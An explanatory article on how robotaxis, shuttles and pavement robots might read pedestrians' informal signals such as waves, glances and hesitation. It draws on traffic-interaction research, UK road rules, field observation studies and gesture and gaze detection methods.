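# How AI Agents Can Read and Answer Informal Human Signals in Streets and Other Shared Spaces

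## How people coordinate in shared spaces without words

People who share a street, pavement or station concourse often have to settle who goes first. They mostly do this without speaking, by slowing down, looking up, leaning, hesitating or raising a hand. Robotaxis (driverless taxis), small driverless shuttle buses, delivery robots carrying groceries and meals along pavements, and cleaning robots that scrub the floors of stations and shopping centres now move through the same spaces. To coordinate with people, these machines have to interpret such movements and respond with signals that people can understand.

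A person stands at the kerb halfway along a street, with no crossing or traffic light nearby. As a car approaches, the person glances at it, takes half a step towards the road, stops, and waves.

A pedestrian's wave has at least four plausible meanings, and each calls for a different response from the car. In *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, a review of research on how drivers and pedestrians share attention, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018) show four pictures of pedestrians making hand gestures, without context, and invite the reader to guess what each gesture means. Their answers are yielding, asking for the right of way, thanking, and greeting someone across the street.

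| Meaning of the wave | What the person will probably do | What the car should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Go on" | Stay at the kerb until the car has passed | Keep going, gently |
| "Stop, let me cross" | Step out once the car visibly slows | Brake early and wait until the person is across |
| "Thank you" | Step out now, believing that the car has already given way | Carry on giving way, and on no account speed up |
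| "Hello", to a friend across the street | Hard to tell; perhaps walk over to the friend | Disregard the wave as an instruction and go by the glance, the half step and the stop |

"Stop" and "thank you" call for nearly the same driving, so confusing them does little harm. Mistaking "thank you" for "go on" is dangerous, because the car drives on just as the person steps out. Mistaking "go on" for "stop" is safer but can produce a standoff, in which both wait because neither can tell who will go. A hand movement may also carry no message. Rasouli and Tsotsos call such movements "adapters", which include scratching and rubbing, and some of them look a lot like a wave from a distance.

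### Signals, cues and intent

The wave is an informal signal, meaning a movement, look, gesture or pause that conveys what someone will do or wants others to do but has no fixed legal meaning. A cue is broader and includes anything observable that changes the probability of an intent, whether or not the person meant to convey it. A bus about to leave from the far side of the road is a cue that the person wants to cross, but not a signal. Intent is what a person is about to do or is trying to do, as distinct from the path they are on. The person at the kerb may fully intend to cross even though they are not yet on any path at the moment of the wave.

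The addressee of a signal is the person or vehicle it is meant for. The addressee is the car in the first three readings of the wave and the friend in the fourth. Safe Driving for Life's *Communicating with other road users* advises British drivers who see a signal used incorrectly to think about what it could mean, then decide whether the sender meant it for them, before acting on it. The addressee can also be unclear when a machine signals to a group. The review *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) recommends that in ambiguous situations with several pedestrians, an automated vehicle should either direct its message at someone in particular or send none.

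Yielding means letting someone else go first in a way they can recognise. If a car's software has determined that it will wait, but the car still looks as if it is coming, it has not yielded in this sense.

Researchers long used the words "explicit" and "implicit" loosely. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) distinguished them by what a behaviour does for the person who performs it. Implicit communication changes that person's own movement or perception, and others can also read it as a signal or a request. The standard example is slowing early to let someone pass. Explicit communication, such as a wave, a horn or a flash of the headlights, conveys a message without changing the person's own movement or perception. By this test, everything in the kerb scene except the wave is implicit. The half step carries the person towards the other side and also shows that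 they want to get there. The glance lets them see the car, and lets the driver see that they have seen it. Later work such as *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) keeps the same distinction.

Markkula and colleagues deliberately made these definitions depend on what an observer can interpret, because they saw no clear-cut, objective way to establish whether a road user holds an intention or knows that they are giving information. A machine at the kerb, like a researcher watching a video, has only behaviour to go on.

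A signal can have two meanings at once. When a person waves a car ahead, the wave means both "you go ahead" and "I will go after you". The first is a request, which the car may decline. The second is arguably more useful to a machine because it predicts where the person will be.

They call the underlying problem a space-sharing conflict, a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users will soon want the same patch of ground at the same moment. It becomes an interaction only if both sides adapt. If a person waits and a car passes without changing speed, only the person has adapted, so this is not an interaction. But a driver who has seen the person and deliberately keeps looking straight ahead to show that the car will not stop is interacting.

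### How people on foot read one another

The classic account of how walkers manage this is the sociologist Erving Goffman's *Relations in Public* (1971), which treats the pedestrian as a kind of vehicle, a pilot in a "soft and exposing shell" of clothes and skin. Walkers avoid collisions partly through what Goffman called externalization, or body gloss. They use the whole body to show others what would otherwise be hidden: their direction, their speed, and how determined they are to keep their course. They also scan a long oval area, stretched out in front and narrow at the sides, which changes size with the density of the crowd. On an American pavement, a walker glances at oncoming people when they are about three or four paving squares away, sees that their course is clear, and stops attending to them.

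That quick glance, the body check, is enough when nobody's course is in doubt. When two courses seem to collide, or one of them is unclear, people do more. A walker can wait until the other person is looking and then take up a course conspicuously. A more careful walker then checks that the other person has noticed, by meeting their eyes or seeing where they are looking. Goffman called this a checked body check. It assumes that the other person will act safely if they have perceived the situation. Finally, one of them can propose an arrangement and the other can agree. Proposals that leave the other person slightly better off usually succeed.

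The person at the kerb uses most of these signals in about two seconds. The glance is a body check, and the half step shows where the person intends to go. The wave, if it means "go on", offers to let the car go first, and the person then waits for an answer.

Smith (2017) disputes parts of Goffman's account in *The practical organisation of space, interaction, and communication*. He filmed people crossing Seven Dials in London, a "shared space" junction of the kind where planners remove the usual lanes, lights and priority markings and people work out who goes moment by moment. Smith thinks Goffman makes the walker too much of a lone strategist, always alert to competition and shame, when most people in a street are not trying to get the better of anyone. He also doubts that eye contact matters as much as people suppose. One man in the footage keeps his head turned towards an approaching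 van for five steps, curves towards the pavement and quickens for two paces. The driver can see from this, without eye contact, that the man has noticed the van and is getting out of its way. If Smith is right, this should make the task somewhat easier for machine builders, because a camera can detect a turned head from farther away than it can detect a gaze.

People also pretend not to notice traffic. Smith cites Ken Liberman's study of another busy crossing, where some pedestrians stepped out while acting oblivious, trusting drivers not to hit them. If a pedestrian doesn't look at a car, that is therefore weak evidence that they haven't seen it.

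### What the rules of the road leave open

Goffman thought that informal understandings dominate among people on foot, while formal ones are central on the road. The two systems meet at the kerb, where British law often does not decide who goes first. The *Introduction* to the Highway Code separates rules worded with "MUST", which are legal requirements, from rules worded with "should", which are advice that a court may still use to establish liability. Drivers must give way to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. They should give way to people waiting at one, and to people crossing or waiting to cross a side road into which the driver is turning. None of these rules covers a person waiting at an unmarked kerb elsewhere. Drivers there still owe care to people who are easier to hurt, but that duty does not settle who has priority.

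The code does not give drivers priority either. Its chapter *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* states that the rules "do not give you the right of way in any circumstance" and only advise when to give way. It also warns of unmarked junctions where nobody has priority.

The Highway Code also discourages some of the informal signals people use. Under the Code, drivers should flash their headlights only to show that they are there, and should never treat another driver's flash as an invitation to proceed. Rule 195, reprinted in *Pedestrian crossings rules 191 to 199*, advises drivers not to wave, flash or hoot pedestrians across a zebra crossing, since another vehicle may be approaching. The reason is sound, because a driver who waves can vouch only for their own car, but people still wave pedestrians across.

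Merlino and Mondada (2018), in *Crossing the street*, describe pedestrians using gaze and gesture to negotiate their right to cross. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports that pedestrians commonly claim priority by putting a foot on the road or looking at the oncoming car. Custom can also override the written rule between drivers. Rasouli and Tsotsos describe a "psychological right of way" at junctions without signals, where the law requires drivers to yield to traffic from the right, but the street's width, its lighting or the presence of shops may determine whether they do.

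Their review also retells the case of a 34-year-old woman who was extremely cautious at stop and yield signs. She had four accidents in four years and was legally at fault in none of them. In three, another vehicle hit her from behind, one of them a police car. One case is weak evidence, but it is plausible that the drivers behind her were relying on a local norm that she did not follow. A local norm is a shared expectation about who gives way, how people show it and what they owe in return. A machine that follows the written rules to the letter may have the same kind of accidents.

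### Where a machine can lose the signal

Robotaxis, shuttles and pavement robots typically sense what is around them, predict what it will do, plan a movement and carry it out, repeating these steps many times a second. Some newer systems train a single neural network to do several of the steps. The system can fail to take account of a person's wave at any step.

Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range finder) first record the scene, and software then picks out the people in it. Much can be lost at this stage. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide that spans 60 degrees, a hand ten centimetres across covers only about four pixels when the person is forty metres away. A parked van may hide the half step. If the software reduces each person to a box with a position and a speed, it discards the glance and the wave, however good the camera is.

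Prediction means forecasting where each person will be over the next few seconds. A forecast that only extends current motion will leave a person who stands waving at the kerb there indefinitely. A forecast that includes gestures can still give every wave the same meaning, or assume that the wave is meant for the car. Rasouli and Tsotsos borrow a distinction between two models of communication from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson. In a code model, each signal pairs with a message, which the receiver decodes. In an inferential model, the receiver works out what the sender meant from the context they share. Understanding a wave at the kerb requires inference, so a dictionary of gestures will not be enough. The forecast also has to account for the machine's own influence, because whether the person steps out depends partly on whether the car slows. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication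 using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) stresses that a vehicle must estimate how people will react to what it is planning to do.

A machine may read a person's signal correctly but not use it at the planning stage, when it picks a path and a speed. If the planner treats anyone near the edge of the road as an obstacle that might move at any moment, the car will brake whether the person signals "go on" or "stop". A person who signals "go on" then sees the car halt, so both keep waiting.

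The person then has to interpret the car's movement as a reply. If a car is going to yield but brakes late, it looks for a second or two as if it won't stop, and the person steps back. The exchange has then failed because the reply was unclear, even though every earlier step worked.

### The missing driver

Pedestrians usually start by judging a vehicle's speed, its distance and the gaps in traffic, according to the literature reviewed in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts, 2025). They then seek eye contact or a wave from the driver to confirm their judgment, especially when the situation is ambiguous. When nobody is at the wheel, they can't get that confirmation.

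Markkula and colleagues point out that people show where they are looking because they have to turn their head and eyes to look, whereas a vehicle's sensors typically do not point towards what they are perceiving. A robotaxi may have tracked the person at the kerb for five seconds without giving any outward sign, so the person has nothing to check and Goffman's checked body check fails. The person can go only by the vehicle's movement and any lights, symbols or sounds its designers add to the outside. Markkula and colleagues hold that, at least in theory, an automated vehicle could achieve any purpose that a human driver's behaviour achieves, given a suitable substitute. This does not establish how well the substitutes work on real streets.

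People don't look for a driver in a delivery robot or a floor scrubber, but these machines also lack abilities that pedestrians use to avoid each other. Pedestrians can twist, duck and turn sharply, so they can wait until the last moment to move aside. Wheeled robots mostly can't, and they have no shoulders to turn to show which side they will pass on.

Before a car reaches the kerb, its designers have to find out which signals people in that place use, and how often. The car then has to detect glances, gestures and hesitations, and identify whether the person is alone, in a queue or in a group, and what the place is for. It can use this information to assign probabilities to the four readings of the wave, though it will often have to act before one is clearly the most likely. It also has to make its own intent clear, first through movement and then perhaps through lights, displays and sound.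 Designers need to handle signals from police officers and others who direct traffic separately, because drivers are legally required to obey some of their gestures. Where these cars pass the same kerbs all day, people may start to wave, wait and step out differently, which would change the customs the designers set out to learn.

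## Observing which signals people in a place use

Before designers can program a car to respond to a wave at the kerb, they need to know whether people on that street wave and what usually happens next. Asking people reveals only part of this, because most of them cross a road without thinking much about how they do it. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, questioned pedestrians in three cities right after they had crossed. In Athens, only two people added anything when asked what else had helped them judge whether it was safe. One answered "no, I just passed" and the other "I don't remember".

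Researchers mostly learn which signals people use by watching them. Some study a few encounters closely to find out what a movement means to the people involved. Others check hundreds of encounters against a fixed list of movements to find out how often each one occurs. Designers need both kinds of study, because a count of waves is little use without knowing which ones mean "stop" and which mean "thank you".

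### Following one encounter move by move

The detailed method is interactional video analysis, which grew out of the study of turn-taking in conversation. A researcher films ordinary encounters, preferably from several angles, because a camera that shows the pedestrian's face will often miss the driver's hands. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes how Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University did this by riding driverless shuttle buses over a long period.

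The researcher then goes back through the recordings and picks out fragments, short passages where road users have to deal with one another. Fragments where something goes wrong are especially useful, because people's reactions show what they had expected. For each fragment, the researcher writes a transcript that puts every step, turn of the head, gesture and change of speed on one timeline. The order matters because a pedestrian who waves before a car slows may be asking for something, while one who waves afterwards is probably saying thanks.

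To work out what the wave meant, which the transcript doesn't show, the researcher looks at how the other person interpreted it, as shown by their response. If a pedestrian raises a hand and the driver brakes, the driver has apparently taken the hand as a request to cross. The pedestrian's next move is a check on that reading. Stepping out accepts it, whereas stepping back and waving again suggests that the driver got it wrong. Conversation analysts call this the next-turn proof procedure. It falls short of strict proof, since the driver may have braked for a pothole, so analysts also look for the same pattern in other fragments and for cases where the expected response doesn't come and somebody repeats the signal or sounds a horn.

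Eden, Nanchen and colleagues (2017), in *On the Road with an Autonomous Passenger Shuttle*, analyse an encounter in the Swiss town of Sion in this way. A driverless shuttle with an attendant on board is turning left towards a blind spot when a car behind tries to overtake. The attendant looks at the driver and signals "stop" with his hand. When the driver doesn't comply, the attendant makes the gesture bigger, speaks aloud, tilts his head and fixes his eyes on the driver, who then waits. Once the shuttle is safely round the corner, the attendant waves the car on.

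An observer with a checklist would probably record "driver stopped after hand gesture" and miss that the driver treated the first gesture as open to challenge and that the attendant had to escalate to get his way. The shuttle was driving itself throughout and could not have done what the attendant did. But this is one fragment with one attendant, so it can't show how often drivers in Sion refuse a first request.

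Working at this level of detail is slow, so collections of video stay small. One study of self-driving cars that halt in traffic used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023). *The Trouble with Autopilots* (Brown and Laurier, 2017) also used public videos, of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car. Such footage is easy to get, but people are more likely to post a near miss or a confrontation than an uneventful drive, so a repertoire of signals built from it will overrepresent trouble. A camera left running on the street in question avoids this bias.

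### Five elements of vehicle movement

Barry Brown, Eric Laurier and Erik Vinkhuyzen applied interactional analysis to traffic video from India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States to learn how vehicles communicate through movement alone. They identified five basic elements: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. The everyday examples of these elements below do not come from the footage.

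| Element | Example | How others might take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaps | A driver in a slow queue lets a space open up opposite a side road | An offer to let someone in |
| Speed | A driver eases off long before reaching a waiting pedestrian | An offer to let them cross |
| Position | A car at a junction creeps over the line | A request for the next turn |
| Indicating | A driver signals towards a lane that has no room | A request to make room |
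| Stopping | A driver stops well short of a narrow stretch of road | A preference for going second |

Brown (2024) explains in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that road users combine these elements to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences. For example, a driver may indicate to request a space in a full lane. If a second driver, already in that lane, drops back a little to offer a space, the first driver accepts by moving across. If the second driver closes the gap instead, the request has failed, and the first driver can make it more urgent by edging towards the lane line with the indicator still on.

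The meaning of each element in this exchange depends on context. A gap is an offer when someone has just asked for one, but in free-flowing traffic the same gap is only a safe following distance. A record of local signals therefore has to include sequences as well as individual movements, along with quantities such as how large a gap has to be before people there treat it as an offer. These quantities may well vary more from place to place than the elements do.

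### Coding 701 encounters

Lee and colleagues took the other approach. On weekdays in November and December 2017, their teams stood at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich, all with a speed limit of about 50 km/h and none with traffic lights controlling the crossing. Drivers had priority everywhere except at a zebra crossing in Munich. The observers watched the next pedestrian who seemed about to cross while a vehicle was approaching, rather than choosing encounters that looked interesting. One observer watched the pedestrian and another watched the driver. Both described what they saw into a voice recorder, then filled in a digital form together.

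The form listed 99 types of event, which the researchers later merged into 20 categories covering pedestrians' movements, looks and gestures, and drivers' movements, signals and gestures. They kept the 701 of 989 observations in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the shared space at about the same time.

| Site | Encounters | Pedestrian slowed or stopped | Pedestrian looked towards vehicle | Pedestrian gestured | Driver gestured |
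| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leeds, junction | 200 | 85% | 88% | 4% | 2% |
| Athens, junction | 211 | 56% | 86% | 4% | 3% |
| Munich, junction | 107 | 78% | 88% | 4% | 10% |
| Munich, traffic island | 87 | 99% | 98% | 11% | 6% |
| Munich, jaywalking site | 25 | 96% | 80% | 0% | no data |
| Munich, zebra crossing | 71 | 66% | 93% | 13% | 5% |

Explicit signals were rare everywhere. No driver sounded a horn and only two flashed their lights. About 6% of pedestrians and 4% of drivers made a hand gesture. People must have communicated mostly through movement, and those interviewed in Leeds and Athens also reported relying much more on what the vehicle did than on what the driver did.

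The figure for drivers is less reliable than it looks because it rests on only 19 gestures. Observers had usable data on drivers' hands in just 475 of the 701 encounters, and the 10% at the Munich junction is five drivers out of fifty. The published rates also combine "waved hand", "raised hand sideward" and "raised hand in front" into "hand gestures", so they can't be used to distinguish someone offering to wait from someone asking a car to stop, which a machine needs to do.

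Rothmüller, Rasmussen and Vendelbo-Larsen, three of the paper's co-authors, helped to develop the form and used it in Leeds. In their earlier paper, *Designing for Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (2018), they point out that the form dealt mainly with one pedestrian and one vehicle, and treated everybody else as part of the surroundings. Observers could put anything unusual in a notes field, but nobody had analysed the notes when that paper was written. They also object to assuming that a rare signal is unimportant. In one diagram made from the data, drivers gestured in only 1% of cases. One researcher might conclude that a driverless car needs no substitute for the gesture, and another that those few cases are the ones where people need one.

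To find out which, the three ran a smaller study of 34 encounters at the same Leeds junction. They watched people cross between cars in dense, slow traffic and interviewed them straight afterwards. These pedestrians could see a car slow down but often couldn't tell whether it was slowing for them or for the queue ahead. In one case, the driver resolved this doubt by making eye contact and then waving. The doubt seems reasonable, since in the large sample from the Leeds junction, 58% of vehicles slowed for other traffic and 30% for the pedestrian under observation. Slowing is ambiguous on a street like that, so a wave, though rare, is valuable because it shows whom the driver is slowing for.

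Some coding schemes also impose a fixed length on encounters. *InterAct-Video* (2025), a dataset for testing how well AI models answer questions about traffic footage, divides eight hours of video into 10-second clips. Almost nothing changed in shorter clips, and longer ones contained too many interactions to annotate. The 10-second limit is sensible for that purpose, but it cuts off the beginning or end of any longer negotiation, and so can lose the response that would have shown what a signal meant.

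### Why people might gesture more in virtual reality

Researchers also study crossings in virtual reality, where participants can't be run over. Gesture rates measured there can differ greatly from those measured on the street, even when both are accurate. If pedestrians in a simulation gestured in 70% of encounters, compared with the 6% that Lee and colleagues recorded outdoors, several ordinary features of experiments could explain the gap.

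The instructions matter most, because participants who know that the car can recognise a gesture, or that the experiment is about communication, will try gesturing. If a gesture makes the car stop, they will repeat it on the next trial. They also can't easily wait a few seconds for the car to go by, as many people on a real street do, because the experimenter has put them there to deal with it. And no friends or strangers are around to make them feel silly about gesturing.

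Rothmüller and colleagues point out more generally that experimenters deliberately remove most of the influences found in real traffic to isolate cause and effect. They also doubt that results from one virtual street will hold across different traffic cultures. A high rate of gesturing in virtual reality is therefore evidence that people are willing to gesture when it works, but poor evidence of how often they gesture now. A car that expected a wave from most pedestrians in Leeds would misread nearly all of them. The simulated rate could become more relevant if cars began to answer gestures reliably, since people would then have a reason to make them.

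### Whether eye contact matters

Lee and colleagues quote driver handbooks from California and Arizona that tell pedestrians to make eye contact with approaching drivers. Some studies they review find that eye contact plays a role, but others find that pedestrians often don't even notice the driver.

The researchers' observations can't settle how much pedestrians and drivers used eye contact. The observation form originally had a category for clear eye contact, but the researchers dropped it after a trial because observers couldn't identify eye contact with any certainty. In the interviews, 27% of pedestrians reported using eye contact to show that they wanted to cross, and 27% reported that a driver had returned it. About half of those interviewed in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver.

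A separate team of data scientists concluded from the same observations that pedestrians don't look for eye contact or gestures from drivers, so automated cars might not need a substitute for either. Rothmüller and colleagues call this a misinterpretation. They often couldn't see the driver from where they stood, and they wrote "looked at driver" only when they were sure, so many of the people they recorded as looking at the vehicle may have been looking at the driver. The objection seems right, but it provides little evidence that pedestrians do look for eye contact.

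The coloured part of a human eye is about 12 millimetres across. From 30 metres away it covers about 1.4 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), and a person with normal sight can just make out details of about one arcminute. At that distance, the pedestrian might see the driver's eyes but could hardly tell where they are pointing, even without reflections on the windscreen. At 10 metres the same eye covers about four arcminutes, so its direction should be easier to judge. But a car doing 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, which is too little time for the pedestrian to base a decision on the driver's gaze. At 10 km/h it takes 3.6 seconds, which is enough for a look and a nod.

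If that is right, the two camps disagree partly because they observed different streets. Eye contact can help little on a fast road but quite a lot in a slow queue, where Rothmüller and colleagues found people using it. An earlier study of crossings also found more eye contact on slower roads.

A pedestrian's look towards a vehicle can still be useful when neither side can see the other's eyes. Across the six sites, 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle. Looking gives them information about its speed and distance, and the head turn can show the driver that they have noticed the car, as with the man Robin Smith filmed at Seven Dials. Rothmüller and colleagues report an eye-tracking study of drivers in Athens in which encounters were clarified significantly more effectively when the pedestrian looked towards the vehicle. Designers should therefore record head turns and their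 timing, and use the term "eye contact" only when they have asked the people involved or fitted them with eye trackers.

### Streets without marked priority

Lee and colleagues expected more explicit communication at lower speeds and in close quarters, conditions found in shared streets like Seven Dials. In *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, Wang, Hespanhol and colleagues analysed video from a small electric car that a person drove around the University of Sydney on 52 days over 14 months. About 5.6 hours of the video came from two shared pedestrian areas and an underground car park, where the car travelled at roughly 7.6 km/h. In those hours they found 304 interactions, nearly one a minute.

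Pedestrians again signalled mainly by moving. They changed their path in 36% of interactions, moved aside from where they were standing in 13%, and stopped to give way in 7%. They smiled towards the car in 9% and nodded in 1%. Only two pedestrians gestured to give way. In 8%, somebody warned a companion about the car, from which the driver can also tell that the group is about to move.

The most common behaviour was prolonged or repeated gazing, which occurred in 42% of interactions and which the researchers attributed to curiosity. This makes looking harder to use as a cue, because someone who stares at an unusual vehicle may not plan to cross in front of it. The staring will presumably fade as the vehicle becomes familiar.

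A few rare events are easy to miss in the percentages. In one, a player in a ball game noticed the car, crossed his hands in front of his chest to stop the game, cleared a path and beckoned the car through. In another, a wheelchair user and two helpers were blocking a narrow entrance without realising it. The car waited for two and a half minutes, too long for a 10-second clip to capture, until a passer-by explained the problem to them and then smiled and nodded at the driver.

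These rates are not directly comparable with those from Leeds, Athens and Munich. Wang and colleagues coded an interaction only when a pedestrian reacted, so the total leaves out people who ignored the car. The driver also avoided honking or communicating directly with pedestrians, which probably reduced the number of gestures they made in return, and 82% of the interactions took place on a single avenue. The study gives a good picture of how pedestrians there behave around a slow car whose driver avoids communicating with them, but very little idea of how they would respond if the driver returned their gestures.

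People still have ideas about who has priority when road markings are removed. Wang and colleagues cite European trials of driverless shuttles in which pedestrians thought they had priority over the shuttle where there were no road markings. In British shared spaces, by contrast, some people went out of their way to use a dedicated crossing.

### Comparing one country with another

Local differences can be large even under the same rule. The *INTERACTION Dataset* (2019) contains drone recordings of traffic in the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria. It includes American, German and Chinese roundabouts where entering drivers must yield to those already inside, so that researchers can compare driving cultures where the nominal rule is the same. Movement tracks from such recordings are good for measuring gaps and speeds, but they omit glances and waves.

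Sometimes the road layout creates the local signal. Brown told Stockholm University that American drivers at four-way stops have to work out who arrived first, in what he calls "a kind of subtle cooperative dance". European drivers meet roundabouts more often and get less practice at this. An essay on urbanNext, a weaker source, describes people in Old Delhi making tiny stops to adjust their course and brush past one another, while traffic in Hanoi moves slowly without stopping. If this is accurate, a brief stop is normal when people cross paths in Delhi but could disrupt everyone behind in Hanoi.

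Other differences between places are easily mistaken for national ones. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 84% of pedestrians at the Athens junction kept their pace while crossing, against 41% in Leeds and 21% at the Munich junction. The gap might reflect Greek custom, or it might reflect differences between the sites and the people using them. The Leeds site was next to a university and 83% of its pedestrians were young adults, while the Athens site was in the city centre, where most were middle-aged and 65% were men walking alone. With one comparable junction in each city, nobody can separate the effect of the country from that of the street. The four Munich sites differ from one another about as much as the cities do, so designers would do better to keep separate records for each street.

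### What to record, and when to stop

A useful entry for a raised palm describes its form and duration, who made it and for whom, and what both parties were doing just beforehand. It then gives the addressee's response, the delay before it, and whether the first person accepted or corrected that response. It includes the video clip so that others can challenge the interpretation. It also notes the speed of traffic, the length of any queue, who had formal priority and the time of day. Finally, it gives how many encounters included the gesture, out of all those in which an observer could have seen it, including those where nobody signalled. An agent needs this figure to estimate how unusual it is for someone to raise a palm, or not to, in that place.

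Researchers usually stop collecting material when more of it no longer changes their categories, a point they call saturation. Wang and colleagues developed their codes on the first 26 weeks of video, revised them on the other 26, and applied the final version to all 52. Rothmüller and colleagues built a framework from their first round of interviews and tested it on two more rounds.

The Good–Turing estimate makes the judgement less subjective. The chance that the next signal will be of a kind not yet on the list is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of signals seen. If observers have recorded 400 signals and seen 12 kinds only once, that chance is about 3%. If a particular signal has never appeared in *n* independent encounters, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. No gestures appeared in 25 encounters at the Munich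 jaywalking site, so the true rate there could still be as high as about 12%, twice the average across all six sites.

Both estimates apply only to the conditions the observers sampled. Lee and colleagues avoided rush hour because it was too hard to follow two individuals in the crowd. But Rothmüller and colleagues found explicit signals more often in dense, slow traffic, so a record made at eleven in the morning can look complete and still lack most of the signals people use during rush hour.

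Designers can also test a record by using it to predict how people respond to signals. They can take clips that weren't used to build the record, pause each one just after a signal, and ask someone who knows the local signals only from the record to predict what the addressee will do. If people who live nearby predict much better, they are using something that the record doesn't yet contain.

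## Detecting gestures, glances and hesitation

Once designers know which signals people in a place use, the car has to detect them in its sensor data as it drives. Waves, glances and hesitation need different measurements. A wave is a movement of the arm relative to the body, a glance shows up mainly as a turn of the head, and hesitation, such as an interrupted half step at the kerb, is a change in how fast someone moves towards the road.

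### Gestures from body keypoints

Gesture recognition systems usually reduce the person to a stick figure. A neural network called a pose estimator marks a fixed set of body points, or keypoints, in every video frame, and a second program classifies how they move. *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) used 17 keypoints: the nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles.

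A keypoint's position in the image depends on where the person is standing and how far away they are, so the researchers measured it relative to the body:

normalised position = (keypoint − midpoint of the hips) ÷ torso size

Torso size is the average distance between the shoulders and the hips. If a wrist is 90 pixels above the hips and the torso measures 60 pixels, the wrist's normalised height is 90 / 60 = 1.5. If the person is twice as far away, the figures become 45 and 30 pixels, and the normalised height is still 1.5.

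One frame can't show whether a raised hand is still or waving, so the team calculated 76 features for each clip. Of these, 71 describe position, such as the average height of each wrist, and five describe movement, such as each wrist's speed. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then assigned the clip to one of four classes.

The dataset had 180 clips: 53 of "stop", 28 of "go", 48 of "thank and greet" and 51 with no gesture. Position features alone gave 83% accuracy and movement features alone gave 67%. Together they gave 87% overall but only 71% for "stop", probably because some people use much the same arm movements to stop a car, wave it on or thank the driver. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 54 clips, with 12 of 17 "stop" clips classified correctly. If so, the true accuracy for "stop" could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 87%.

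The clips also made the task easier than it is on a street. Each was cropped to show one person from the front, and the researchers had cut out the frames before and after the gesture. A car gets continuous video and has to detect when a gesture begins. The researchers also left out movements that didn't fit their definitions, including a side-to-side arm wave that meant "stop it!".

The most useful single feature was the speed of the left hand, which Mahdi and colleagues attribute to people on the right-hand side of the road signalling mostly with that hand. If they are right, the classifier may do worse with people on the opposite kerb. Testing it on mirror images of the clips would be an easy way to check.

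A 17-point stick figure also has no fingers or palms, so it can't show whether a hand is making a thumbs-up or a fist, or whether a palm faces the car or the person's own chest. Some pose estimators mark the hands too, but a hand 40 metres away is only about four pixels wide and shows very little detail.

### Glances when the eyes are too small to see

In images from the camera described earlier, which are 1,920 pixels wide and span 60 degrees, a head 16 centimetres across covers about 60 pixels at 4 metres, 30 pixels at 9 metres and 16 pixels at 17 metres. A lens with half the field of view gives the same pixel counts at roughly twice the distance but captures less of the street.

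Gaze estimates are less accurate when faces take up fewer pixels. *GazeOnce360* (2026), a system that estimates the gaze of several people from one fisheye camera, was off by an average of 9.2 degrees for faces 60 to 90 pixels wide and 11.3 degrees for faces 30 to 60 pixels wide. At 10 metres, an 11-degree error shifts the estimated point of gaze by about two metres, roughly the width of a car. That is accurate enough to show that someone is looking up the road rather than at their phone, but not which of two neighbouring vehicles they are looking at.

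Human eyesight has similar limits. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019), over 90% of people could not determine a driver's gaze from 15 metres, which agrees with the previous section's estimate based on the size of the eye.

Developers often use the direction of the head and body as a stand-in for gaze. In *Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?*, Belkada, Bertoni and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to decide from body keypoints alone whether a person was looking at the camera. When tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, the network scored 92.5 out of 100 on average precision, a measure of how well a detector separates true cases from false ones across all thresholds. A network that used images of the head scored 77.3. Keypoints probably transferred better because they leave out clothing, background and weather.

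However, nobody had measured where these pedestrians were looking. For the second dataset, four online workers judged each person from the image, and the team kept only labels on which at least three agreed. The network learned to reproduce human judgements of whether a pedestrian was looking towards the car, and the score leaves out the cases that the workers found hardest.

*FlexGaze* (Li and Soleymani, 2026) estimates gaze from an image of the head alone, even when the person is in profile or facing away. To get enough training data, Li and Soleymani used other AI models to guess what each person in a photograph was looking at and how far away it was, then calculated the gaze direction. They labelled 3.24 million heads this way, all at least 16 pixels across. Where measured gaze was available, the labels were off by 15.9 degrees on average, compared with 37.7 degrees for always guessing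 the average direction. Further training on measured gaze should correct some of this error. The system also estimates how certain each direction is, so a car can give less weight to a poor view.

### How much gaze adds to a forecast

*Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (Li, Feng and Krueger, 2026) measures how much gaze helps predict pedestrians' paths when the eye data are nearly perfect. Fifty-one people in virtual-reality headsets walked across a simulated shopping street in Delft while driverless shuttles approached at 15 km/h. The researchers varied the angle of approach, whether the shuttle yielded, whether it displayed a signal, and whether a second shuttle followed three or five seconds behind.

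The researchers had 537 crossings after discarding faulty recordings. A neural network received two seconds of each person's movement and their distance from the shuttles, and predicted the person's position over the next two seconds. The researchers then added other information and compared the prediction errors at the end of those two seconds.

| Information added to movement | Average error after 2 seconds | Reduction |
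| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.90 cm | – |
| Head direction | 23.19 cm | 3.0% |
| Eye gaze | 22.95 cm | 4.0% |
| Situation (angle, yielding, display, number of shuttles) | 22.66 cm | 5.2% |
| Eye gaze and situation | 21.88 cm | 8.5% |

The best combination improves the forecast by two centimetres on average, which would rarely change what a shuttle should do. The gain may be larger when someone is deciding whether to cross, and in some of the examples the fuller model predicted a hesitation that the simpler one missed. In others it did worse, typically when people changed course suddenly.

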